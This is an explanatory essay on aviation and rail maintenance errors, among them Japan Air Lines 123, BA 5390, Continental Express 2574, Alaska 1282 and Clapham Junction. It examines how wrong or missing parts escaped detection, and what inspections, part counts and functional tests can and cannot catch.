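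### 12 August 1985

The 747 had already made four flights that day when it left Tokyo for Osaka at 18:12 with 524 people aboard. The co-pilot, who was training to become a captain, was flying from the left-hand seat, and the captain sat on the right. At 18:24, as the aircraft neared 24,000 feet, bay 2 gave way, and the rest of the joint broke almost immediately. Part of the upper half of the bulkhead folded backwards, leaving a hole of two to three square metres.

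The hole was far larger than the relief door could handle. Pressure in the tail rose to 3 or 4 psi and blew off the rear end of the fuselage, which housed a small auxiliary engine. Air also rushed up into the hollow vertical fin. At about 4 psi the fin began to break apart from the inside, and within a few seconds of the hole opening, most of it had come off, along with the rudder.

The 747 had four separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, so the crew could still fly if one or more failed. But pipes from all four ran close together through the tail, and the break-up cut them all. The pilots almost immediately lost the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the rudder. They lost the ailerons within about a minute and a half as the remaining fluid drained away.

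The crew knew they had lost hydraulic pressure but probably never knew that most of the fin was missing. With nothing to steady it, the aircraft rolled from side to side by as much as 40 degrees while its nose rose and fell, at times changing its height by about 4,000 feet in a single swing. The pilots tried to control the climb and descent with engine power, and lowering the landing gear with the electrical backup helped reduce the pitching. They stayed above 20,000 feet for about 18 minutes without putting on oxygen masks, and the Commission thought that lack of oxygen had probably impaired their judgement to some extent. It could not establish why they had left the masks off.

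Near the end of the flight, the crew extended the wing flaps electrically. The aircraft banked steeply to the right, dropped its nose and fell at more than 18,000 feet per minute. It hit a mountain ridge in Gunma Prefecture at around 18:56, about 32 minutes after the bulkhead burst. Rescuers reached the remote site the next morning and found four survivors, all seated near the back. The Commission judged that a safe landing had been almost impossible.

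### Whether a later inspection could have found the cracks

The last C check ended on 5 December 1984, about 1,240 flights before the crash. The Commission estimated that the largest cracks were then about 10 millimetres long, with about 8 millimetres showing beyond the rivet heads and straps. Records from airlines and manufacturers suggested that inspectors can usually find cracks of 25 to 50 millimetres when little blocks their view.

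The investigators then calculated the chance that one inspection would find a crack of a given size. They assumed that an inspector who had not been told where to look would have a 50 per cent chance of seeing a crack 25 millimetres long, and no chance of seeing one shorter than 2 or 3 millimetres. On those assumptions, a crack with 10 millimetres showing had about a 10 per cent chance of being found. Since there were many cracks, the chance of finding at least one was between 14 and 60 per cent.

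The Commission drew no firm conclusion from this, and the range is too wide to support one. The upper end looks optimistic, because the inspectors' work cards dealt mainly with corrosion at the bottom of the bulkhead and with its rim. Two more detailed inspections had not yet come due on this aircraft. One was part of a sampling programme, and the other, which covered the bulkhead's outer edge, was not required until 30,000 flights. But finding one crack might have been enough, because it would have given a mechanic good reason to examine the whole joint.

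Nicotine stains may have been an easier clue. Passengers smoked on airliners in those years, and air leaking through the joint carried nicotine with it. Investigators found nicotine between the sheets from rivet 21 to rivet 78, which closely matches the altered stretch from rivet 30 to rivet 83. Nobody could have seen it there without taking the joint apart, but near rivets 41 and 50 it had also blown out onto the back of the bulkhead, where an inspector might have noticed the stains. The Commission could not tell whether those stains were already there in December 1984.

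The lavatory door faults are a less convincing clue. Crews reported 33 of them between February and August 1985, including 28 at the rearmost lavatories. A twisted rear fuselage could jam a door, but 22 of the faults happened on flights between Osaka and Guam, and other 747s on that route had the same trouble.

Japan Air Lines traced the lavatory fault to the coat room behind the lavatories, which crews had been filling with magazines, newspapers and 550 sets of earphones. The airline loaded another 747 in the same way and pressurised it on the ground. The gap around one lavatory door shrank until the door was hard to move. With the coat room empty, pressurising the aircraft did not affect the door. After the airline enforced the loading rules, five aircraft flew the route from April to September 1986 without a fault at that lavatory. The Commission accepted this explanation but could not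 completely rule out some lasting distortion from the 1978 tail strike.

### What changed afterwards

The first changes aimed to stop a burst bulkhead from destroying the aircraft. Boeing designed a cover for the opening between the tail and the fin, and in April 1986 the FAA ordered airlines to fit it within six months. In 1987 the FAA also required a fuse in one of the four hydraulic systems. The fuse closes the pipe if fluid starts to pour out, so a break in the tail would leave the crew some control. Boeing also strengthened the bulkhead on new 747s by adding two more straps and reinforcing the centre. The FAA later amended its design rules to make manufacturers consider what happens when cabin air bursts into a smaller compartment.

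Boeing also asked airlines to inspect the bulkhead more thoroughly. For the short-range version of the 747, the type that crashed, it called for a visual inspection every 2,400 flights, made from behind the bulkhead. After 24,000 flights, mechanics were to add detailed checks every 4,800 flights, using methods such as eddy currents, which can reveal cracks the eye would miss.

These intervals might not have saved Flight 123. Japan Air Lines was already looking at the back of the bulkhead at every C check, every 1,600 to 2,200 flights. The aircraft crashed after 18,835 flights, more than 5,000 before the detailed checks would have begun. Counting from the aircraft's first flight makes sense for a bulkhead in its original condition, but the faulty joint was newer than the aircraft and already worn out.

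Orders aimed at repairs came closer to the problem. In October 1985 the FAA told US operators to inspect the back of the bulkhead on every 747 for signs of damage or repair and report their findings in detail. Such an inspection would have shown that the Japanese aircraft's bulkhead had been repaired. Finding the cut plate would probably have required instruments or the removal of some rivets, because the joint looked correct from outside. Japan Air Lines tested six of its other short-range 747s with eddy currents and found no cracks.

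Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau inspected the airline's maintenance department and told it to set up a long-term programme for monitoring structures damaged in accidents. Such monitoring starts from the repair, so it can begin while the aircraft is still young. This idea later became part of the wider rules for reassessing old repairs, but too late for the China Airlines 747 that broke up in 2002, whose tail had also been damaged.

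## Refitting parts: wrong and missing bolts

Most maintenance is simpler than the Japan Air Lines repair, in which a team changed the design of a joint and left no record of it. Mechanics remove parts, do the job, and refit the same parts or matching ones. This should leave the aircraft as it was, but refitting parts is riskier than removing them.

The psychologist James Reason explained the risk of refitting parts wrongly with a bolt that carries eight lettered nuts, which must go back in their original order. The nuts can come off in only one order, because each one blocks the next. They can go back on in 40,320 orders (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and all but one are wrong. If the mechanic can also leave nuts off, the number of possible results rises to 109,601.

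The example is exaggerated, since most aircraft parts fit in only a few places, but it shows a real difference between removal and refitting. A mechanic taking parts off can see the next nut to undo. When putting them back, the mechanic has to rely on memory or a written list, because a forgotten bolt doesn't block any later step and the panel that goes on afterwards often hides the empty hole.

### The windscreen of British Airways Flight 5390

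In the early hours of 9 June 1990, a shift maintenance manager at Birmingham Airport replaced the left windscreen of a British Airways BAC One-Eleven. It was his first night shift in about five weeks, two of his engineers were away, and the extra staff who helped on other nights did not work on Fridays. Nobody needed the aircraft that day, but a team was coming in on overtime to wash it, and he wanted it ready for them.

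The One-Eleven's windscreen went on from the outside, so cabin pressure pushed it away from its frame. Ninety bolts held it, screwed into nuts on the inside of the frame. The AAIB identified three types of bolt in the case:

| Part number | Length (inches) | Diameter (inches) | Where investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A211-8D | 0.8 | About 0.19 | The correct bolt; 2 of the 80 recovered from the old windscreen |
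| A211-7D | 0.7 | About 0.19 | 78 of the 80 recovered from the old windscreen; 6 of 90 on the new one |
| A211-8C | 0.8 | About 0.16 | 84 of 90 on the new windscreen |

The manager glanced at the maintenance manual but did not look up the bolts in the parts catalogue, because he assumed the ones he had taken out were right. Some had damaged or corroded heads, so he decided to replace them. He took one to the store, compared it with the stock and correctly identified it as a 7D. The stores supervisor, who had been in the job for about 16 years, told him that the windscreen took 8Ds but did not insist.

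The store had only four or five 7Ds, so the manager drove across the airfield to an unattended set of drawers, where the light was poor and the labels had faded. He held the old bolt against the ones in a drawer and judged by eye and touch that they matched. The bolts in the drawer were 8Cs, about 0.026 inches (0.66 millimetres) too thin. He needed glasses for small print and wasn't wearing them, though the AAIB did not think this could explain most of that night's errors.

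The bolts had no markings that could have shown him his mistake, because under the British Standard the manufacturer printed the part number only on the packet. Investigators later checked the unattended drawers. Of the 269 that had both a label and stock, 163 held only the parts on the label and nine held none of them. Even so, the AAIB did not accept the misplaced stock as an explanation, because the manager knew which part number he wanted and had not used the labels.

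### Why thin bolts felt tight

Both sizes of bolt have 32 threads to the inch, so the thinner one will screw into the larger nut. The threads of a matching bolt and nut overlap by about 0.017 inches on each side. A bolt that is 0.026 inches thinner loses 0.013 inches of that on each side, which leaves about 0.004 inches, or roughly a quarter of the normal overlap. Small variations in manufacture could leave some bolts with almost none.

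Tests fit this estimate. British Airways and the AAIB screwed 8C bolts into the same type of nut and measured the twisting force, or torque, at which the threads slipped. They slipped at 4.7 pound-inches on average and 12 at most, and some slipped at zero. The manual specified 15, but the manager had set his screwdriver to 20 because, in his experience, these bolts worked loose. None of the thin bolts can have reached that setting.

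The manager thought that the bolts had reached the set torque. A torque-limiting screwdriver slips when it reaches its setting, and the user feels the slip. What he felt that night was the bolt threads slipping. In tests with a similar screwdriver at a low setting, the AAIB could not tell the two sensations apart, although a higher setting gave a clearer click. The manager's own screwdriver contained old grease that had broken down, which made its release less distinct.

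He could have seen the difference if he had been able to watch the bolt, because a bolt stops turning when a torque screwdriver releases properly. But he was stretching across the nose from a badly placed platform, and his left hand, wrapped around a loose-fitting screwdriver bit, hid the bolt head.

He missed other clues. The smaller bolt heads sat too deep in their holes, right next to the correctly filled holes of the other windscreen. He had picked six longer bolts for a strip at the corner, found that they didn't fit, and reused six old 7Ds there. Those would have tightened properly, unlike the 84 he had already fitted. The next night he changed a windscreen on another One-Eleven, noticed that it had 8Ds, and decided that the two aircraft must have been built to different standards.

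### From the hangar to 17,300 feet

The new windscreen weighed 60 pounds, so if the bolts had carried all of its weight in the hangar, each would have held about two-thirds of a pound. A quarter of the normal grip was more than enough to hold that.

In flight, the cabin air pushed outwards on the whole pane. The AAIB's report gives the force that drove the captain through the opening as about 5,357 pounds. The load on the glass just before it blew out was probably similar, since the same pressure acted on the same area. Each of the 90 bolts would then have carried about 60 pounds, about 90 times its load on the ground.

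A sound bolt of this size can easily hold sixty pounds. The designers used 90 bolts to stop air leaking past the seal, and far fewer could have held the glass. But little of the thin bolts' thread engaged, and they had already slipped during tightening. Once they pulled out, the six old bolts would have had to hold nearly 900 pounds each. Investigators found one of the six still in the frame, with its head pulled through the windscreen.

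The short bolts on the old windscreen had lasted four years because their shortness did much less harm. A correct 8D stuck out about five threads beyond the nut in most places. A 7D was a tenth of an inch shorter, or about three threads, so it still passed right through the nut and gripped fully. Checks after the accident found 41 short bolts on two other British Airways One-Elevens and 107 on two of another airline's four. These bolts may never have caused a failure by themselves, but they were dangerous because the next mechanic might copy them, as the Birmingham manager tried to do.

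On 10 June the aircraft took off for Malaga with 87 people aboard. As it climbed through 17,300 feet the windscreen blew out, and the captain, who had loosened his lap strap, went halfway out through the opening. Cabin crew held on to his legs while the co-pilot flew to Southampton, where they landed 22 minutes later. The crew thought the captain was almost certainly dead until he began to kick during the descent. He survived with broken bones, frostbite and shock.

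### Why nobody had to check the windscreen

British rules called for a second inspection at each "Vital Point", a place where a single assembly error could lead to catastrophe. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) did not apply the term to structures with many fasteners. The rule was also optional for large aircraft of older designs, including the One-Eleven.

Exempting parts with many fasteners from a second inspection makes sense if the fasteners fail independently. One bad bolt in 90 hardly matters, and the chance of dozens of unrelated bad bolts is tiny. But one person had chosen 84 of the windscreen's bolts from one place in one visit, so a single misjudgement affected nearly all of them. The spare strength that made a second inspection seem unnecessary protected the windscreen only against isolated errors.

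The manufacturer did not call for a cabin pressure test after the job either, so the windscreen was first tested under pressure on a flight with passengers. The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would very probably have found the error. The airline's response supports that view. Once it knew about the thin bolts, it checked every windscreen bolt in its One-Eleven fleet just by looking at the heads, which was possible because an 8C head has 27 per cent less area than the correct one.

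### A job split between shifts

Fifteen months later, a Continental Express Embraer 120 went back into service in Houston with a tail part missing half its screws. The aircraft was scheduled for new deice boots, rubber strips that keep ice off the front edge of the horizontal stabiliser. To replace a boot, mechanics unscrew the whole front edge on that side, which is held by about 47 screws on top and another 47 underneath.

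The FAA's online case study *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes how the work passed from one shift to the next on the night of 10 September 1991. The evening shift began the job to help the night shift. An inspector climbed on to the tail, about 20 feet up, and removed the top screws from the right side and then the left. The night shift replaced the right boot and refitted the right edge, but nobody put back the top screws on the left. The bottom row still held the left edge in place, and the empty holes could not be seen from the ground.

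The work cards were in a package assigned to the night shift, so the evening supervisor had not handed them out, and his mechanics had nowhere to record what they had done. The evening inspector wrote a note on the handover sheet, but the incoming inspector had already read the sheet. Nobody told the night supervisor or mechanics in person. The night crew had moved the aircraft outside to make room for another, and when the night inspector went up to the tail to help with the right side, he did not see the holes in the dark.

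The next morning, as the aircraft descended through 11,500 feet, the left front edge tore off. The stabiliser lost much of the downward force that kept the nose up, the aircraft pitched down, and the left wing failed about six and a half seconds later. All 14 people aboard died.

The airline had not classed the work as a "required inspection item", the American category for jobs that need a formal independent inspection. The evening inspector knew the left side was unfinished, but he was no longer independent because he had worked as a mechanic that night, taking out screws.

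### Four missing bolts on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

The Alaska Airlines error began during a repair in a factory. The fullest account is the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

The Boeing 737-9 has an opening on each side behind the wing for an extra emergency exit. Airlines that fit fewer seats don't need the exit, so a panel called a *door plug* fills the space. Twelve stops on the plug sit just inside 12 matching stops on the frame, and cabin pressure presses them together. The plug can come out only if it first slides up far enough to clear them. Four bolts prevent that, and Boeing calculated that either of the lower two would be enough on its own.

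Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, fitted the left plug with its bolts in place. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit's workers on site had to replace the rivets, but only Boeing could open the plug to give them access.

The two companies took more than two weeks to sort this out. On 6 September a Spirit contractor signed off on new rivets, but a Boeing inspector found that somebody had only painted over the old ones. The contractor had confused the aircraft with another. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept moving down the production line. On 17 September someone warned in Boeing's tracking system that any removal the job required had to be written up first.

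The message referred to a *removal record*, a document that Boeing requires whenever anyone disturbs a part that has passed inspection. It cancels the earlier approval, lists the steps for putting the part back, and names the people who must sign for each step. A record for the plug would have required the four bolts and an inspection.

Nobody wrote a removal record for the door plug, which was open by the morning of 18 September. Boeing allowed only its door team to do this work, and the one member who regularly opened plugs was on leave that day and the next. On the evening of the 19th, when no door team member was on duty, someone closed the plug. A photograph sent at about 18:39 shows it shut, with three of the four bolt positions empty and the fourth out of view. None of the employees who gave the NTSB statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed it.

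Insulation and wall panels then covered the plug. On 20 September a quality inspector gave final approval to the work order that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that approval meant checking that every listed step had a signature, and did not involve looking at the aircraft. No signature was missing, because the list didn't mention the plug. The Japan Air Lines paperwork had looked complete in 1978 for much the same reason.

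### How the plug stayed on for 154 flights

Alaska Airlines put the aircraft into service on 11 November. It flew for eight weeks without its four bolts.

The NTSB removed the bolts from the matching plug on the right side to see how easily it would move. The plug weighed 63 pounds and two springs beneath it helped to push it up, yet shifting it took more than 150 pounds of extra force. That explains why the left plug didn't fall out on its first flight. In the air, though, bumps and vibration repeatedly reduced its effective weight. Boeing analysed nine flights and estimated that this weight had dropped to about 25 pounds at one point.

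So the plug crept upwards, and investigators found parallel lines of dirt near its seal marking its positions on earlier flights. On the right-hand plug, the gap at the bottom was 0.079 inches when the plug was fully closed and 0.63 inches when the stops were about to disengage. If the left plug moved the same distance over 154 flights, it averaged less than four thousandths of an inch per flight, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, though the real movement was probably less even. The NTSB concluded that a routine check before take-off could not have detected the movement.

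The accident is hard to classify as either growing damage or a dormant fault that needed a trigger. Nothing was cracking or wearing thin, but each flight used up a little of the remaining margin.

On 5 January 2024, six minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon, the plug came off at 14,830 feet. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy in the row ahead. The two seats nearest the hole were empty because the passengers who had checked in for them arrived late at the airport. The pilots landed back at Portland 14 minutes after the plug came off. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries.

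The NTSB found no evidence that the plug's movement had caused the aircraft's earlier pressurisation warnings. A light that warns of trouble in the automatic pressure controls had come on during four flights, including one on each of the two days before the accident. The airline had asked for more troubleshooting and kept the aircraft off certain extended-range flights. The controllers' memory recorded the same fault each time, which matched an intermittent failure in a microchip. The manufacturer had seen that fault in 10 of 585 repaired units, all with chips from the same batch. On the two flights with detailed data, the backup controller took over and the cabin pressure stayed normal. Better troubleshooting would probably have led the airline to replace a controller without discovering that the bolts were missing.

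### Why there was no removal record

The NTSB could not find out why nobody wrote the record, but it found many possible reasons. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases between Boeing and the FAA, some of them about missing records.

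Of the five door team members investigators interviewed, one had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and the other four had less than two. Those four had all written removal records for other jobs, but none had opened a plug. New staff learned mainly by working alongside colleagues, so they saw rare jobs only if one came up.

Boeing's files list 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft between 2018 and January 2024. These records show that staff could follow the procedure, but not how often they failed to, because the files leave out any opening that nobody recorded.

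Boeing and Spirit have since designed changes that rely less on paperwork. Two extra devices would hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the wall panel until both were engaged. Cords would keep the loosened bolts hanging beside their holes in plain view. In May 2025 the companies were still working towards FAA certification, and Boeing expected to start fitting the changes to new aircraft in 2026.

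### What each check can catch

No single check would have caught all of these errors.

| Check | Flight 5390: wrong bolts | Flight 2574: unfinished work | Flight 1282: missing bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the part number | Yes | No | No |
| Record of parts removed | No | Yes, if the next shift reads it | Yes, if someone writes it |
| Counting parts out and in | No, all 90 holes were full | Yes | Yes |
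| Independent look at the finished work | Very probably | Perhaps; an inspector missed the holes in the dark | Probably, before the wall panels went on |

Looking up the part number works only if the number comes from the catalogue. Matching a new bolt to the old one, even perfectly, repeats any mistake the last person made. The catalogue could also have been clearer, since its drawing for this version of the One-Eleven showed only the 7D bolt for the neighbouring window, and the correct windscreen bolt appeared only in the text.

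If nobody records a part's removal, its file looks just like the file for a part that nobody touched. Someone other than the mechanic therefore has to ask whether a job will disturb anything else. The inspector who signed the final approval at Renton said the time to ask was when Boeing first ordered the rivet repair. Boeing also had a second chance, because its procedure for postponed work, properly applied, would have sent people back to check the area around the plug, including for open holes.

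Counting fasteners takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone understanding the job. Forty-seven spare screws are hard to explain away if they stay with the aircraft and the next shift knows where they came from. Counting tools would not have helped in any of these cases, because it guards against leaving a tool inside the aircraft.

### Whether a second signature makes the first person careless

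The usual objection to independent inspection is that a mechanic who expects someone else to check the work may take less care, and an inspector who trusts the mechanic may look less closely. British Airways had a related policy that quality "cannot be policed into a product", and it encouraged engineers to take responsibility for their own standards. Manufacturers that let workers certify their own output had typically saved money and reduced scrap.

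The AAIB pointed out that factories normally test a product before it leaves, while some aircraft maintenance isn't tested until the aircraft flies. It also argued that engineers are unlikely to spot their own mistakes, because they expect their work to be right.

The accidents offer some evidence on each side. In December 1992, 15 months after the Flight 2574 crash, another Continental Express Embraer 120 began to vibrate after take-off. A mechanic had left 14 screws out of a panel on the left wing, and the inspector who checked the job had not noticed. Boeing's inspector had likewise passed the faulty Japan Air Lines joint. These cases show that a second person can miss an obvious fault, but not that the prospect of inspection made the first person careless. The Birmingham manager had no inspector to check his work, and he still ignored the catalogue and the stores supervisor's advice.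 The AAIB thought he had probably been working this way for some time.

Accident reports are poor evidence of whether a second inspection helps, because they leave out the errors that inspectors caught. A fair test would compare similar jobs with and without a second inspection.

If inspectors catch half of all errors, a second inspection is worth having unless it makes mechanics err more than twice as often. If they catch nine in ten, mechanics would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. But if they catch only one in ten, an 11 per cent rise in mechanics' errors is enough. The objection that a second inspection makes mechanics err more is therefore weak unless the inspector only checks signatures and doesn't look at the bolts.

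Inspectors' time is limited, so airlines also have to choose which jobs get a second inspection. After the windscreen accident, the AAIB recommended that the CAA reconsider self-certification for safety-critical work when the aircraft returns to service without a *functional test*, a check that the system works.

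## Testing altered work before use: the Clapham Junction rail crash

British Rail, which ran Britain's trains in 1988, carried out a functional test on the signal that later failed at Clapham Junction. The signal passed because it worked correctly that day. Its circuit contained an extra wire, which did no harm until somebody disturbed it two weeks later. To find the wire in time, someone would have had to compare the wiring with the drawing.

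### How a signal detects a train

A signal controls entry to the stretch of line beyond it. A small electric current runs through the rails of that stretch, in a loop called a *track circuit*, and keeps a relay energised. The energised relay holds its contacts closed, so a second current can flow through them and let the signal show green or yellow (yellow warns the driver to expect a red signal further on). When a train enters the stretch, its wheels connect the two rails and short out the track circuit. The relay loses its current and its contacts open, which cuts off the second current and turns the signal red.

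Engineers chose this arrangement so that most faults stop the trains. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the signal turns red even if the line is clear. A *wrong-side failure* is a dangerous fault, such as a signal that shows green or yellow when it should show red. It can happen when current reaches the signal by a route that bypasses a relay. An extra wire can therefore be more dangerous than a missing one, whereas the danger on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 came from bolts missing from the door plug.

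The signal in this case, WF138, stood on the line into Waterloo, just under a mile before Clapham Junction. Two track circuits, one near and one far, covered the line beyond it. The signal was supposed to show green or yellow only if the relays for both were energised.

### The wire left behind

The new signal WF138 was part of a scheme to replace equipment around Waterloo that mostly dated from about 1936. On Sunday 27 November 1988 a senior technician connected its wiring in the relay room at Clapham Junction. Under the old system, one wire had run straight from the far circuit's relay to a fuse. The new route also went through the near circuit's relay. The technician had to connect the new wires and disconnect the old one at both ends. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the official inquiry, thought a competent person could have done this safely in under half an hour.

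Pulling the old wire out was impractical because the insulation on the wires around it had become brittle. The accepted alternative was to cut the loose end short, cover it with new tape and tie it out of reach. The technician disconnected the old wire at the relay but only pushed it aside, with its end bare and uncut. He left it connected at the fuse, underneath the new wire.

The technician couldn't remember doing the job, so Hidden worked out what had probably happened from the man's habits. He normally taped bare ends, and leaving a wire on a fuse was out of character. Hidden concluded that somebody had interrupted him just as he was about to apply the tape, and that he later believed he had finished. Colleagues had come in that morning with a problem from the work outside, which is consistent with an interruption. But his assistant was out of the room for almost all of the work, and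 nobody saw what happened at that moment.

### Two weeks of correct signals

For the next two weeks the loose end touched nothing. Current could reach the fuse only through both relays, so the signal turned red behind each train as it should.

On Sunday 11 December the same technician replaced the relay next to the far circuit's relay. These relays are slightly larger and heavier than a car battery, and moving them disturbed the nearby wires. The old wire moved back to where it had been for years, with its bare end touching its former terminal. Current could now reach the signal without passing through the near circuit's relay, so a train on the near circuit no longer turned the signal red.

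The line reopened between 4 and 5 a.m. on Monday. Signal WF138 was already faulty, but this mattered only if a train reached it while the train ahead was still on the near circuit. Trains averaged about five minutes apart between 06:10 and 07:40. The timetable called for 12 trains in the half hour before 08:10, twice as many as in the previous half hour.

The fault had visible but confusing effects. While a train was on the near circuit, the signals behind it cleared too early. When the train reached the far circuit, WF138 turned red and the preceding signal changed from green back to yellow. Some drivers saw this and assumed that the signalman had changed the route ahead.

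The driver of the 07:18 from Basingstoke saw signal WF138 turn red as he approached it. He stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman, trusting WF138 to protect the back of his train. But his train was standing on the near track circuit, where WF138 couldn't detect it.

At about 08:10 a train from Poole came round the curve, with every signal allowing it to proceed, and hit the back of the Basingstoke train despite full emergency braking. The impact threw the Poole train sideways into an empty train going the other way. The 35 people who died had all been in the first two coaches of the Poole train. Another 69 people had serious injuries and 415 had minor ones. The driver of a fourth train stopped about 60 yards behind the wreckage.

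### Why the signal passed its test

The testing engineer did only a functional test on 27 November. He left out the wire count, in which someone other than the installer checks that the number of wires on each terminal matches the drawing. He also left out a buzzer test, which checks the connections wire by wire. The table shows what each check could have found.

| State of the old wire | Signal with a train on the near circuit | Signal with a train on the far circuit | Wires on the fuse |
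|---|---|---|---|
| Properly disconnected | Red | Red | One, as drawn |
| Loose end pushed aside (27 November to 11 December) | Red | Red | Two |
| Loose end touching its old terminal (12 December) | Green or yellow | Red | Two |

Until 11 December, a functional test could not have distinguished the faulty wiring from correct wiring, however carefully the engineer did it, because the old wire had no effect he could observe. Similarly, the weak joint in the Japan Air Lines bulkhead did not affect the leak test. Counting the wires at the fuse would have revealed the fault on any day, because there were two instead of one. In a statement to Parliament, a minister accepted that routine checks could and should have found the faulty work (Hansard, 1989).

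Altered signalling needs both a functional test and a *conformity check*, such as a wire count. A functional test shows how a system behaves in the conditions the tester tries. A conformity check compares the system with its design, so it can find a difference that has had no effect yet, but it can't find a mistake in the design. Six months before the crash, a drawing for a British Rail signal near Queenstown Road, the next station towards Waterloo, left out one of the track circuits. A wire count there would have confirmed that the wiring matched the faulty drawing. A functional test should have caught the error, but the tester apparently didn't do one.

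A functional test could have exposed the Clapham fault only after the relay change on 11 December. But British Rail's rules did not require a testing engineer for a like-for-like replacement, and the technician was supervising himself that day. Testing only the new relay would probably have missed the fault, because the wire that had moved belonged to an adjacent circuit.

London had already had a fatal accident after a small job that nobody tested. On the night of 7 to 8 May 1938, the District line's signalling at Charing Cross changed from direct to alternating current, and an inspector tested the altered circuits and found them correct. Nine days later, an installer tidying the new wiring put one wire on the wrong terminal. According to the Ministry of Transport (1938), this made the signal beyond the platform clear about 30 seconds early. Trains ran without trouble for about four and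 a half hours because there was no congestion. At 9:55 a.m. a train ran into the back of another in the tunnel at about 20 miles an hour, and six people died.

The Charing Cross error took effect at once, so a functional test of a few minutes would have found it. The chief lineman knew the rule requiring a test after any alteration, but it hadn't occurred to him that such simple work could go wrong. The inspecting officer asked for scrupulous testing after every alteration, "however trifling it may be".

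Train drivers at Charing Cross reported the fault, starting about 15 minutes before the collision. A station foreman shouted the first report across the tracks to a porter. The porter telephoned the next station and said the signal was stuck at red, although the driver had said it was stuck at green.

### The instruction that nobody followed

Written instructions required a wire count at Clapham Junction. The signalling department had good reason to insist on one, because three faults had appeared in new signalling near Oxted, south of London, within days of it coming into use in November 1985. In the most alarming, a signal showed green when it shouldn't have, partly because two wires shared a terminal meant for one. Nobody had done a wire count there. The department's inquiry found that some staff routinely left old and new wires connected together to speed up the changeover, and the department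 told the depots to make full wire counts.

In May 1987, 18 months after Oxted, the department issued SL-53, an instruction on testing new and altered signalling that required a wire count. The technician's supervisor never received a copy. The testing engineer, who was temporarily filling a post he hadn't wanted, had found one in his in-tray but didn't think he was responsible for applying it. He had not done a wire count for British Rail in ten or eleven years.

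His predecessor had glanced through SL-53, disliked it and filed it. He nonetheless cited it in a new certificate, because the old form referred to a rule that British Rail had abolished in 1972 and he needed a replacement. Staff had to sign the certificate to confirm that they had tested their work in accordance with SL-53. The testing engineer signed it for the work on 27 November.

The engineer who had led testing for the whole region until that year believed that SL-53 would not come into force until after a trial at Forest Hill, where work still hadn't started when the inquiry held its hearings. His draft checklist for the instruction left out wire counts, and his manager added them without asking about the omission. Hidden concluded that nobody would have counted the wires if either man had been testing that day.

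This is strong evidence that the testing engineer's carelessness was not the main problem. Hidden went further and found that the crash would not have happened if managers had learned from Oxted and Queenstown Road. That seems right about the wire count, since Oxted had shown that this check was necessary, and it would have found the old wire. But issuing SL-53 had changed nothing, and British Rail ran no course on testing in the three years between Oxted and the crash.

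### Habits and hours

The technician had worked for British Rail for 16 years, and his superiors thought highly of him. He did not usually cut old wires back or tie them away, and he often reused old insulating tape. Nobody had told him this was wrong, so he believed a wire he had pushed aside was safe. Hidden found the same habits among other technicians and even supervisors in the department. British Rail's barrister accepted at the inquiry that the company was to blame for these habits.

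The technician's habits mattered because they removed the protection against an occasional lapse. Had he cut the old wire short, its loose end could not have reached its old terminal, even though he forgot to disconnect the wire at the fuse. Disconnecting it at the fuse would also have prevented the fault, however badly he left the other end.

Hidden was more cautious about the effect of working hours. In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28 per cent of the workforce had worked every day, and another 34 per cent had taken only one day off a fortnight. The technician could double his basic pay of £8,000 a year with overtime. He denied being tired, and Hidden did not accept that the staff were exhausted, because the weekday work was light and Sundays included hours of waiting. But Hidden thought it more likely than not that working without days off had dulled the technician's concentration.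 This inference is reasonable, though no evidence directly ties the lapse to his hours.

Managers could have reduced the overtime by matching the work to the staff available. In early 1986, one of them had planned the weekend jobs around the staffing levels of the time, and nobody revised the plan as people left. The men chose which weekends to work by ticking a sheet on the depot noticeboard. As a result, the technician often worked with people whose abilities he didn't know. That Sunday he did most of the wiring himself because he was uneasy about his assistant's shaking hands.

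### Did a supervisor see the wire and keep quiet?

According to a widely repeated story, a supervisor noticed loose wiring at Clapham Junction and told nobody. The web page *Clapham Junction* attributes the story to the Hidden inquiry and says the supervisor did not want to "rock the boat".

Hidden's findings contradict it. The supervisor responsible for the technician on 27 November spent the day on the track, helping a gang with manual work, and did not enter the relay room. Hidden states that the old wire "went unseen". On 11 December the technician was supervising himself. A more senior signal engineer visited the relay room on the first Sunday afternoon, but Hidden criticised him for not understanding the purpose of wire counts.

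The supervisor would probably have missed the loose wire even if he had inspected the work, because the relay was on the bottom shelf. He told the inquiry that he would walk round the racks but check the tops of relays only if they were at his own height, because he didn't carry a lamp.

Protect, a whistleblowing charity, gives a different version in *1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster*, saying the inquiry found that drivers noticed an anomaly and did not stop to report it. This is closer to the truth, since some drivers did see unusual signals that morning. But two expert witnesses disagreed about whether the drivers should have reported them. Hidden preferred the evidence of the signal engineer, who thought it was reasonable for the drivers to assume that the signalman was responsible.

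Making it easier for staff to speak up would not have helped at Clapham Junction, because nobody had looked at the finished work. That remedy suits cases where a supervisor knows about a fault and keeps quiet.

### Recommendations and results

Hidden made 93 recommendations, several of them about the wiring. He recommended that technicians cut back and insulate disused wires, and that an independent person inspect and test the work according to a plan. He also recommended training and certification for testers, and refresher courses for technicians every five years.

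Two more recommendations, which the printed list omitted and a corrections slip restored, covered project control. British Rail was to put one identified person in overall charge of each new scheme. That person would appoint a project manager responsible for the work from the first estimate to completion.

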